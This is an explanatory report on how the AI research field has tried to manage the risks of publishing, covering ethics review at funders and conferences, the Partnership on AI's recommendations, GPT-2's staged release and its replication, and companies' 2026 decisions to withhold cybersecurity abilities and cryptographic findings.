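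The programme first chose the proposals it wanted to fund based on their scientific merits. At least two professors then read each proposal, usually one from a related field and one from a different discipline. They wrote comments and rated their concern from 1 to 5, but the applicants did not see the rating. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals and asked some applicants to respond. It could recommend against funding, but the programme made the final decision.

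In its first year, the panel considered 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported every proposal. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether they would replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would concentrate on those likely to stay anyway. The researchers agreed to design the tutors assuming a teacher would be in the room, and to work with experts on educational equality.

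In a less reassuring case, a team wanted to develop a non-invasive way to detect stress at work and recognised that employers or repressive governments might use it for surveillance. When the panel asked for specific safeguards, the researchers wrote about protecting their own data, not about what would happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the system's privacy features in all their papers. The panel accepted this, but an employer who wanted to monitor staff could ignore the explanation.

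Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and all were willing to go through the review again. In the later journal version of the study, *Ethics and society review* (2021), Bernstein and colleagues reported that 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project (margin of error 37% to 77%). This is better evidence of early influence than any from the conferences, but the researchers were describing their own behaviour after receiving a grant, and a few had applied partly because the programme included an ethics review.

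According to Stanford HAI (2024), by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for more than $67 million of research. The most common risks were bias, in 80% of HAI projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%. One team was developing software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic and realised from the examples on the form that somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, found existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. A conference ethics reviewer would have seen the software only after it was finished.

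Few funders offer the same opportunity. Prunkl and colleagues noted that funding bodies tend to ask about benefits to the public, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. Stanford HAI urged the US National Science Foundation to ask about harms as well, and to add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels because a separate process would take more time. Companies that pay for their own research have no outside funder to withhold money. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that a company could instead require a review before a team gets new staff or interns, but the company would still be reviewing its own research.

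### Do researchers want this?

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least part of it. Of these, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that institutions doing machine-learning research should review work before publication if it had some chance of causing harm. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

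The survey described such a review as a serious and well-informed discussion of the ethics of publishing, held by companies, governments or universities. This is closer to the Partnership's advice for research leaders than to a conference panel that can block a paper. Respondents also answered before NeurIPS had asked any of them for extra work, and only one in five strongly agreed. The result is useful given the angry reactions to GPT-2 and to impact statements, because it shows that most respondents were open to the idea, but it does not show that they would accept being overruled.

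While 84% of respondents thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. A panel that asked a team to publish its paper but withhold the model would therefore not have gone against most respondents' views.

### Who has time to do it?

The Partnership acknowledged that peer reviewers were already overworked and that researchers gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. The problem has since grown, with NeurIPS submissions rising from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). The conference needed 20,518 reviewers, and its program chairs warned that recruiting so many brings in less experienced people. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors.

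The ethics reviews are a small part of this work. If reviewers had flagged 3.2% of NeurIPS submissions in 2025, the rate in the main programme in 2023, about 690 papers would have needed ethics review. With two reviews per paper and four or five papers per person, as in 2021, that would take around 300 ethics reviewers, fewer than the 396 people who volunteered in 2023. Giving every submission two ethics reviews would take more than 9,000. A conference can therefore staff a panel for risky papers but not for all papers, so it depends on tired ordinary reviewers to notice the risky ones.

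A language model could now read every submission and suggest which ones the panel should see, a more thorough version of the search NeurIPS ran in 2021. People would still have to check its suggestions. Reviewing projects at the funding stage also saves work, because one project often leads to several papers.

### Whose judgment counts?

Careful readers may disagree about whether a paper is too dangerous because they have different values and tolerate different amounts of risk. At Stanford, panel members disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection, and about whether a badly designed study is an ethical problem or only a scientific one. At NeurIPS in 2022, people argued over whether researchers may train models on whatever they can download from public collections. Laws and customs on such questions also differ between countries, so a panel drawn mostly from a few countries could impose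 its views on everyone else.

The Partnership replied that ordinary peer reviewers also disagree, and that science still functions. It also suggested checking research against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which would give reviewers from different countries a common starting point. This would help reviewers more with a system for tracking dissidents than with a face-swapping model useful to both film studios and blackmailers, where they would still have to weigh a legitimate use against a harmful one.

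This disagreement matters more if the panel can reject papers than if it can only advise. Mistaken advice wastes some of an author's time, and even a disputed comment may be useful, but authors can ignore advice, as many at ICLR apparently did. A veto would give the panel more influence, but when two ethics reviewers disagree on a quarter of the papers they read, a paper's acceptance could depend on which two people reviewed it. In 2021, NeurIPS reduced that danger by having pairs of reviewers advise on ordinary cases and a larger group decide the few that might end in rejection.

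## When should findings, code or models be held back?

The Partnership on AI's white paper gives three examples of what a panel could offer instead of rejection when it considers a paper too dangerous to publish as it stands. Researchers could cut the passages that would most help someone misuse the work, release the work in stages as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, or share the code only with people they have vetted. Staged release is thus one possible remedy under the sixth recommendation, not a recommendation itself. The Partnership wanted researchers to use such remedies only in rare cases, where the risks outweigh the benefits of open publication.

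The Partnership on AI put the practical details on its project page, in a section it described as unfinished. The section divides the decision into when to release the work, to whom, which parts, and on what terms. The Partnership expected most release plans to combine several of these.

### When, to whom, which parts and on what terms

The project page lists five ways to time a release, and each has a drawback.

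| Timing | When the work comes out | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Once the researchers are satisfied that safeguards exist | They may never be satisfied |
| Staged | Weaker versions first, stronger ones later | The weak versions may reveal little about the strong ones |
| Evented | After an outside event, such as a rival coming close to publishing | The researchers must know what rivals are doing |
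| Timed | On a date announced in advance | Safeguards may not be ready by then |
| Periodic evaluation | Undecided, but the researchers announce when they will reconsider | They can keep postponing |

Withholding work gains little once another group is about to publish the same thing, but a lab that waits for that point may not know when it has come. Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2, since researchers usually keep their results private until the paper is out.

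Researchers can also show the work to a few people first. The Partnership suggested trusted collaborators, academics and other experts who could develop safeguards, and sometimes journalists who would report on the research responsibly. Under an "ask for access" policy, anyone may apply and the researchers decide who gets access. Checking applicants takes time, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting people once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms.

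Most AI research has several parts, and researchers can treat each differently. The table applies the Partnership's options to the face-swapping model that needs only one photograph.

| Part | How to limit it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insights | Describe the method in less detail | Report the results but omit the step that makes one photograph enough |
| Data | Publish a small sample, or an encrypted version | Release some test videos but not the training videos |
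| Model | Publish a smaller or altered version | Release a version that makes only blurred video |
| Code | Omit what allows training on a large scale | Publish code that runs on one processor |
| Interface | Let people use the system without having a copy, and limit how often | Let film studios upload their footage to a website |

A group that offers a model only through an interface can still refuse a customer or close the service, which it could not do after publishing the weights.

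Finally, researchers can attach conditions through a licence or a contract. OpenAI's agreement with the partners who studied GPT-2 barred them from sharing the model or using it commercially. They also had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety ground, so the partners needed its approval to publish what they found about its model.

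These measures are meant to make misuse harder, so that fewer people attempt it and others have time to prepare. The Partnership did not expect any of them to prevent misuse permanently, since a criminal will ignore a licence and a determined group can rebuild a model.

### How to delay a paper and still get the credit

Researchers who wait may lose the credit for a discovery to someone who publishes first. The Partnership sketched a procedure for conferences and journals that would reduce this cost:

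1. When the authors submit the paper, they add a note that they are considering a delay. They describe how they are reviewing the risks and ask for the peer reviewers' opinion.
2. If the conference accepts the paper and the authors still want to wait, they ask it to hold publication until a specific date. If it refuses, they can withdraw the paper.
3. The authors tell their employers and add the paper to a log of accepted but delayed publications, which they can show to anyone thinking of hiring them.

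If a conference accepted a paper but delayed publishing it until a fixed date, a young researcher would have something to put on a CV. The research would not stay very secret, because the reviewers and organisers would already have read the paper. A fixed date also works better for a flaw that somebody is already repairing than for a danger with no obvious remedy.

Researchers who want to show the paper to nobody could instead publish its cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, a single changed comma produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. The researchers post the string somewhere that records the date. When they eventually publish the paper, anybody can run the same function on it, get the same string and conclude that this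 exact text existed on that date. (The Partnership wrote of later releasing "the key", but a hash has no key. The researchers simply release the paper.)

A hash does not show that the results are correct, and a rival who publishes in the meantime will probably still get the citations. Someone could also post the hashes of ten papers with ten different guesses and later reveal only the one that proved right. As an alternative, the Partnership suggested depositing the paper with a trusted party, such as a journal, that could confirm the date. This would expose the trick, but the trusted party would then have a copy of the dangerous paper.

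### What OpenAI learned by waiting

A developer can use a delay to learn about possible misuse, as OpenAI did while releasing GPT-2 over nine months. It divided potential misusers into people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. It then watched public forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns.

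Some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that they were writing code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of OpenAI's February announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning had drawn the attention of people who might misuse the model.

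The monitoring reassured OpenAI mainly about amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. They expected staged release to hinder mostly people with low or moderate skills.

OpenAI's partners found more cause for concern. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and picked the most readable results. People found the second-smallest model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They rated stories from the two largest models about as credible as real articles, at around 75%. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story sounded plausible. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly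 began to produce text reflecting each ideology. The extra training also made its text harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, in a test with equal numbers of human and machine-written passages. Its flags would be less reliable on a website where machine-written text is rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts come from GPT-2, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 95 of the 100, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote, so about 84% of its flags will be wrong. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that websites would also need other clues, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

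OpenAI therefore used the time well, and what it learned made it, on balance, more confident about releasing the largest model. But this does not show that the delay prevented any harm, because the amateurs on the forums might have been just as incapable if OpenAI had published everything in February.

### The students who copied GPT-2

Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding the model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, wrote that he had replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his copy. He changed his mind that same month after talking with other researchers, and explained why in a post called *The hacker learns to trust*.

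In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version. They wanted to show that withholding part of the work was futile because a wrongdoer could easily do the same as they had. In an interview for Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Gokaslan criticised OpenAI for waiting several months when people who find software flaws often wait only about a month.

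OpenAI's decision kept such a model from the public for about six months, until two students published one and proved their point about how easy it was. But Leahy's decision shows that a person who can copy a model will not necessarily release it. He had no contract with OpenAI, and conversation was enough to persuade him. Any norm of restraint is still difficult to maintain, because everyone who can build the model has to accept it, and a single published copy makes the model available to all.

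### When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Others besides Gokaslan compared AI with software flaws. GROVER's developers, who built the model to generate fake news for study, argued that wrongdoers would easily build their own and that defenders needed to understand the threat. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model in full, he said they were dangerous and gave this as a reason for researchers to have access to them.

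Shevlane and Dafoe thought people were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking whether AI was similar enough. They asked only whether publication increases or reduces the harm from deliberate misuse, and set aside its other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Publishing a paper might therefore be worthwhile even if it increases that harm.

Publication helps attackers only if they could not have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it. Who is in this zone depends on what the researchers publish. An original idea helps experts who would not have thought of it themselves. Code helps weaker programmers, since experts can reconstruct it from the paper. Model weights help people who cannot afford to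 train the model.

How much defenders gain from publication depends mainly on whether they already knew about the danger, whether a remedy exists, and how much it costs to put the remedy everywhere it is needed. They gain most in software, where a programmer can often repair a flaw completely within weeks and computers install the repair automatically. They gain less with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete defence was to give up having a master key. Defenders gain least with nuclear weapons, because learning how to enrich uranium helps somebody build a bomb but doesn't help anybody build a shelter.

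Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI often resembled the locks. In one recent crime, fraudsters used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. A program might detect the fake, but using it could mean monitoring phone calls and interrupting innocent ones. Attackers can also practise against a detector. When the GROVER team removed the articles its detector had caught, the detector did worse on the rest until the team trained it on many of those.

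They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They based this on a comparison between fields and did not measure the effects of actual publications. They also mostly considered the dangers people discussed in 2019, such as fake text and voices. The comparison with computer security fits much better when an AI system finds flaws in software, because someone can fix them.

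Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the popular excuse that a group may as well publish because another soon will. They wanted researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a good way to choose a norm, since otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by pointing to the others. But a laboratory that has to decide this month also needs to know whether waiting will achieve anything, which depends on what its rivals do.

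### How a demonstration becomes a common tool

Delaying release helps more at some stages than at others. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes how a technique for generating or altering images, audio, video or text comes to be used regularly for harm. Wrongdoers must first realise that the technique could help them. They must then turn it into a tool, which takes skill and money and is easier if the technique fits something they already do. After that, they will keep using it only if it seems worthwhile.

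A technique can stop at any point along this path. By 2019, Face2Face, a method for changing a person's facial expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone making it into an easy-to-use product. Artificial faces had moved much further, since websites let anyone create one instantly and people could use them on fake accounts. Investigators could previously expose such accounts by searching for the original of a stolen photograph, but that search fails when the face is invented because no original exists.

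Ovadya and Whittlestone called this process an "access ratchet", because people rarely lose access to a technology once they have it. A delay is therefore most useful before somebody builds a convenient tool. A lack of misuse so far is also poor reassurance, since a single good app may be enough to make abuse of a technique widespread.

The Recommendations for Responsible Publication of AI Research distinguish between research that produces a ready-made tool, research that produces information a skilled person could turn into one, and research that merely gives somebody an idea. A precaution against one danger can worsen another. If researchers never mention that fraudsters could clone voices, they avoid giving fraudsters the idea, but telephone companies have less reason to prepare. OpenAI faced the same conflict when its warning about GPT-2 prompted useful debate among researchers but less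 useful debate on online forums.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also listed serious obstacles to restricting research. Two harmless papers may become dangerous in combination. A field's aim may itself have a harmful side, since a program that converses convincingly can comfort people or manipulate them. A group that ignores an agreed restriction can gain an advantage over those who obey it. Progress may also come in steps so small that nobody can say which one made the research dangerous. This is a particular problem for a conference panel, which judges one paper at a time. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought that careful release could still reduce harm substantially by slowing the spread of harmful tools, but they had no estimate of how much.

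### The case for openness

Openness has benefits that are missed by only comparing how much it helps attackers and defenders. Other scientists find mistakes by repeating the work, and the Partnership admitted that withholding details stops those scientists as well as criminals. Groupthink is also more likely when nobody outside a laboratory can examine its research. The Partnership noted that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, some people questioned whether nuclear engineering, which has good reasons for secrecy, should be more transparent.

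Secrecy also makes powerful organisations harder to supervise. Shevlane and Dafoe, despite their doubts about publication, pointed out that open research gives outsiders some of the information they need about AI laboratories' work to hold them accountable. If only a few companies can study the most capable systems, the public might be safer from amateur criminals, but it has to rely on those companies to describe the dangers and cannot check what they say.

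The motives of those businesses are the hardest part. The Partnership on AI warned that a company might adopt an overly restrictive release policy in the name of responsibility when it really wants to protect its intellectual property. Whittlestone and Ovadya had the same worry. The company need not be lying, because the same decision can serve both purposes. If it keeps a model on its own computers and charges for access, it can stop some misuse and also prevent competitors from copying its product.

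Warnings can also be good for business, because a company that says its model is too capable to release freely is advertising that capability to investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described the two companies, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

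A company's claim that it is holding something back out of caution is more believable when doing so loses it money, as when it keeps a finished product from paying customers. Keeping a training method secret costs it little and hinders rivals, so this is weak evidence of its motive. A sincere company may still be wrong about the danger, and outsiders need some evidence to judge that.

### What companies released and withheld in 2026

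On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It said that it would soon release the model broadly, but that at first only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Unlike the staged release of GPT-2, this plan gave different people different abilities from the same model.

Five days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies had published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they warned that organisations such as hospitals and water treatment plants had only months to prepare and wrote of "a limited window" for strengthening defences. The practical argument for restricting a model like Astra is that defenders who get the best tool first can find and repair flaws before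 attackers have anything as good. The benefit depends on whom the company trusts, and a small hospital is less likely to be among the first testers than a large software firm.

Companies also had to decide what to do with their models' discoveries. In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, their choices depended on how dangerous each discovery was.

| Announced in 2026 | Discovery | Danger to systems in use | What became public |
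|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and on a reduced form of AES | None at the time | Details of both attacks |
| 30 November | Anthropic's results on lattice-based cryptography | None without quantum computers far beyond today's | The mathematical findings |
| 5 December | Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately | Real, but not immediate | That the weaknesses exist |

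Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK and AES. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand quantum computers. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and the new attack works only on a version that scrambles the data fewer times than usual. The paper notes that neither attack affected any system in operation.

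Publication let other people check the work. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anthropic could therefore share the code so that anybody could confirm that it recovers secret keys and signs messages with them. The AES result is harder to verify because it only makes an attack somewhat faster. A computer can check a formal proof of the improvement, but human experts must first check that it proves the right statement.

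### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret

The December findings concern cryptography in use now. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

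By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, this is a better case for secrecy than GPT-2 was. The US standards agency NIST has approved a remedy, newer "post-quantum" methods that rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But many organisations have to install it, which takes far longer than an ordinary software update. Publishing the attack now would help attackers immediately and defenders only slowly. The secrecy could also end once enough systems have changed, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not set a date for this, so theirs is at most a delayed release.

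The announcement carried a risk, because any capable rival now knows there is something to find. But the companies and the government want organisations to pay to replace their cryptography, and few would hurry without a reason. Revealing the danger while withholding the method is a sensible compromise.

This secrecy does leave the public relying on the word of the companies and the government, because nobody else can check how serious the weaknesses are or whether secrecy is still necessary. The government's involvement makes a purely commercial motive less likely, and a company gains little by hiding a flaw that also threatens its own systems. But the government has its own reason to favor secrecy, since its intelligence agencies could use an unpublished weakness to read other countries' messages.

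Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) the day before. It appeared too early to be a reply to the joint statement, but it deals with the same discoveries, which US authorities had mentioned on 2 December. The two companies cited the article in support of continuing their research. Goldwasser welcomed cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and considered responsible disclosure essential when people need time to protect systems already in use.

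Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. She argued that cryptography became trustworthy because people spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her reasons support continuing the research more clearly than they support keeping its findings secret. If others will make the same discoveries, withholding the method works only for a while, and the open scrutiny she praises cannot begin until other cryptographers see the findings.

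### How much time does holding back a model buy?

A company that withholds a dangerous ability can probably delay its spread by months at most. This is a rough estimate based on the lag between the best closed models and the best models with downloadable weights, which was months rather than years in 2026.

But this lag does not measure how long a particular secret will last. It is based on closed models that anybody can use, so it leaves out any lead the companies' unreleased models have. Developers of downloadable models could also learn from using the public closed models, and might take longer to match one they had never been able to use. But an attacker does not have to wait for a downloadable model if a rival company sells a similar one or somebody steals the original. A high benchmark score also does not mean that a model can commit a given crime, and a model with a lower score may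 be good enough for many crimes.

A single discovery is even harder to predict. Another group might find the same weakness in a cipher next week because it happened to look in the right place, or miss it for years despite having a better model. The length of the lag also does not show whether defenders use the time. The Brown students took about six months to match GPT-2, but people did not get correspondingly better at recognising false stories in that time.

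Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, though they had expected it to take several years. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals find the same weaknesses six months after the December announcement. The two companies would then finish about when their rivals caught up, and organisations with fewer engineers would probably still be exposed. Outsiders cannot tell how much of their lead the companies had already used up by December, because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries.

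## How much was adopted, and why not more?

By 2026, conferences, journals and companies were doing several of the things the Partnership on AI had recommended, but they had started many of them before the white paper came out. On its programme page, *Safety Critical AI*, the Partnership mentions only two responses to the white paper: an editorial in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* and Meta's release of a large language model. The software company Salesforce had used an early draft of the project's questions in 2019.

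### Who used the Partnership's advice?

*Nature Machine Intelligence* is the clearest case of adoption. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the journal cited the white paper in a 2021 editorial introducing a requirement for ethical statements. The requirement applies to research that involves identifying people and related sensitive data, or detecting groups of people, including work with data on their behaviour or social and economic circumstances.

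The journal's rule was narrower than the Partnership had wanted, which was a discussion of consequences in every paper. A paper on a text generator like GPT-2 would apparently not need a statement, because such software doesn't identify people. But the journal did choose an area with a bad record. The Partnership had pointed out that many recent scandals concerned software that classified people or made predictions about them, such as guessing their sexual orientation or trustworthiness from pictures of their faces.

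The citation shows that the editors connected their rule with the white paper, but they might have adopted one anyway. Liesbeth Venema of the journal had contributed to the white paper, so at least one person there was already interested in the problem. The Partnership later told the US government that the editorial endorsed its recommendations, but Srikumar and colleagues, three of whom worked for the Partnership, wrote only that the editorial cited the white paper.

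Meta used the white paper in May 2022, when it released OPT-175B, a language model about as large and capable as GPT-3. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta wrote that it was following the Partnership's guidelines, along with advice from the US standards agency NIST, by publishing all its notes on the model's development, including the full logbook of the training process. According to the Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice*, Meta's researchers had consulted the white paper about what to disclose and how to disclose it responsibly. Meta also released the training code, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

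Here Meta did use the first recommendation, on disclosure, and went further than the white paper asked. Meta later pointed out that the logbook contains practical details that are hard to capture in published papers. But the model's developers already believed that opening it to wider scrutiny was the best way to understand its consequences, so the white paper supported something they wanted to do anyway. They shared a model more than 100 times the size of the one OpenAI had withheld in 2019. A more cautious team could have cited the same white paper to justify withholding the model, because the Partnership gave no rule for when to withhold one. *OPT* (2022) called for the whole AI community to work together on guidelines for responsible language models.

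### Was Salesforce's CTRL a trial of the process?

In a footnote to OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that several members of the Partnership were "already trialling processes" based on the Partnership's project. Their examples were Salesforce's decision to publish a language model called CTRL and the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that spots fake videos. A steering committee from the Partnership advised Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon on the contest's design.

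In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce (2019) wrote that they had considered a preview of the Partnership's project before releasing the model, and listed seven questions from the draft. These included who would use the research, why anybody would want to copy it, which groups it might hurt, and how a science fiction author would turn it into a dystopian story. In its announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, Salesforce also mentioned a careful review process with advice from experts at the Partnership and outside members of Salesforce's ethics council.

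CTRL was therefore a trial of review before publication, but not of staged release. Salesforce immediately published full-sized versions of the model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, and called it the largest language model anyone had publicly released. OpenAI was still withholding its own largest model, which was slightly smaller. Salesforce did withhold its training data, and it asked users to report how they used CTRL and not to use it to promote violence or abuse human rights. It did not say whether the review had led to any of these measures. The Deepfake Detection Challenge may be the better example of what the Partnership later recommended, because the companies got outside advice while they could still change the design.

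All these organisations already had some connection with the Partnership. Salesforce and Meta were members, and someone from the journal had helped with the white paper. These cases show that people close to the project found it useful, but they give little evidence about whether it persuaded anyone else.

### The six recommendations, one by one

The table shows what is known about each recommendation, whoever was responsible for the change.

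| Recommendation | Signs of adoption | Evidence that the white paper caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclose more in papers | Checklists at NeurIPS and language-processing conferences; statements at *Nature Machine Intelligence*; Meta's logbook | Good for the journal and Meta, though both may have acted anyway; none for the conferences |
| 2. Make discussion of consequences normal | Workshops and a few training exercises; many researchers still wait for the paper deadline | None |
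| 3. Review possible harms early | Stanford's review before funding; internal reviews at some companies | None; Stanford began in 2020 |
| 4. Commend people who point out harms | No documented case | None |
| 5. Have peer reviewers judge how authors discuss consequences | NeurIPS reviewers may comment on gaps, but have no separate criterion for it | None |
| 6. Set up a separate review for risky papers | Ethics reviews at NeurIPS, ACL and some other conferences | None; NeurIPS began in 2020 |

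The biggest changes came before the white paper, so it cannot have caused them. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to study the staged release of GPT-2, the platform that let outsiders use GPT-3, and the new ethics rules at conferences. All three experiments had begun by the end of 2020. The Partnership was discussing the same questions with many of the same people and may have influenced some of them in conversation, but nobody can now separate its influence from theirs.

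The first recommendation was the most widely adopted, at least in written policy. Two large language-processing conferences, NAACL and EMNLP, encouraged authors in 2021 to add a section on ethical considerations, and ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for conferences in that field, has its own checklist for responsible research. ICLR asked for less, requiring authors to acknowledge a code of ethics but to write about ethics only when necessary. Disclosure of computing power is easier to check and, judging by the studies from 2026, has been poor.

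The second recommendation concerns conversations inside laboratories, which leave few records. Little seems to have changed by 2023, when Deng and colleagues interviewed researchers and found that most first thought about consequences when a deadline was near.

Some companies have the internal reviews that the third recommendation describes. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) mention a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leaders on AI and a DeepMind review committee that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. However, outsiders rarely learn whether a company reviews ideas before the work starts or only reviews finished systems before their release.

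Nobody has documented a case of the fourth recommendation leading a laboratory to start commending people for pointing out harms, perhaps partly because managers' praise is seldom published. The fifth recommendation has mostly not been followed in the form the Partnership proposed, even at NeurIPS.

NeurIPS and a few others have put the sixth recommendation into practice, mostly through panels that advise but do not decide. But Srikumar and colleagues wrote in December 2022 that most conferences and journals had not started any kind of ethics review. They found it odd that NeurIPS, where much of the research is theoretical, had a review while the leading computer vision conferences did not. Computer vision research leads much more directly to surveillance. CVPR had published ethics guidelines that year, but guidelines for authors do not assign anyone to check a worrying paper.

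### What the Partnership did next

In August 2021 the Partnership tried to interest the US government in the white paper by writing to NIST, which was preparing a framework for managing AI risks. It described the white paper in one sentence and devoted most of the letter to another project it supported, a public database of incidents in which AI systems had caused harm or nearly done so (Partnership on AI, 2021).

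The Partnership on AI (2021) drew more on the white paper in October, in a submission about the National AI Research Resource, a planned service to give American researchers computing power and data. The submission put forward fuller disclosure, regular discussion of consequences, and early review, which were three of the white paper's six recommendations. It also noted that controlling access to computing is one way to influence research. The service could therefore have required an assessment of harms before granting computing time, much as Stanford did with grants, but the Partnership proposed only that it encourage researchers to adopt the recommended practices.

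In February 2022 the Partnership held a workshop for conference organisers with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the effects of data and AI on society. The 29 people who took part included several who had designed or studied the rules at NeurIPS, such as Samy Bengio, Deborah Raji, Brent Hecht and Grace Abuhamad. In their report, *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), CIFAR, the Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute set out five ideas:

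1. Organisers should combine checklists, which get researchers started, with open-ended statements, which can bring out problems that no checklist mentions.
2. They should train authors and reviewers through exercises, not lectures, and share case studies, a list of experts and a list of datasets with known problems.
3. They should invite people whom AI affects, including the online workers who label data, and pay them for their time.
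4. They should give awards to papers that are both technically excellent and ethically careful.
5. They should slow the field down by accepting papers throughout the year, or by letting authors revise a paper and submit it again.

The fourth idea, a prize for careful thinking about harm, would have adapted for conferences the Partnership's advice to commend people who raise problems. The participants also suggested that papers without strong ethical awareness should not win other awards. This could have more effect than a statement nobody reads, because awards help researchers get jobs. But a prize only influences people who expect to win it, and most researchers writing ordinary papers do not.

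The fifth idea dealt with the field's rewards for speed and novelty, a cause that the white paper had mostly left unaddressed. Participants thought these rewards were so strong that researchers would see any ethical review as a delay. They also suggested that authors attach earlier reviews when resubmitting a rejected paper elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2026.

Raji told the workshop that many researchers still had an "over-the-wall" view of their work, in which they hand their results to engineers, who are then responsible for what happens. Raji thought this view made less sense now that companies did so much of the research, because the researcher and the engineer may have the same employer. Kristy Milland, a former online data worker who went into law, urged researchers to treat such workers as human participants and to publish how much they paid them.

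The workshop's organisers called their report "a menu of options" and asked conferences to tell them if they tried anything from it. They also warned that every idea would need money from sponsors or funding bodies. CIFAR announced it in August 2022 in *A Culture of Ethical AI* and said it hoped organisers worldwide would adapt the report.

Four months later, Srikumar and ten co-authors published their article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The co-authors included Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive; Rosie Campbell, who had led the white paper and since moved to OpenAI; and people from Meta, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They reported "low uptake" of ethics review and said that organisations were experimenting largely without coordination. Their verdict is more credible because they had reason to present the project as a success.

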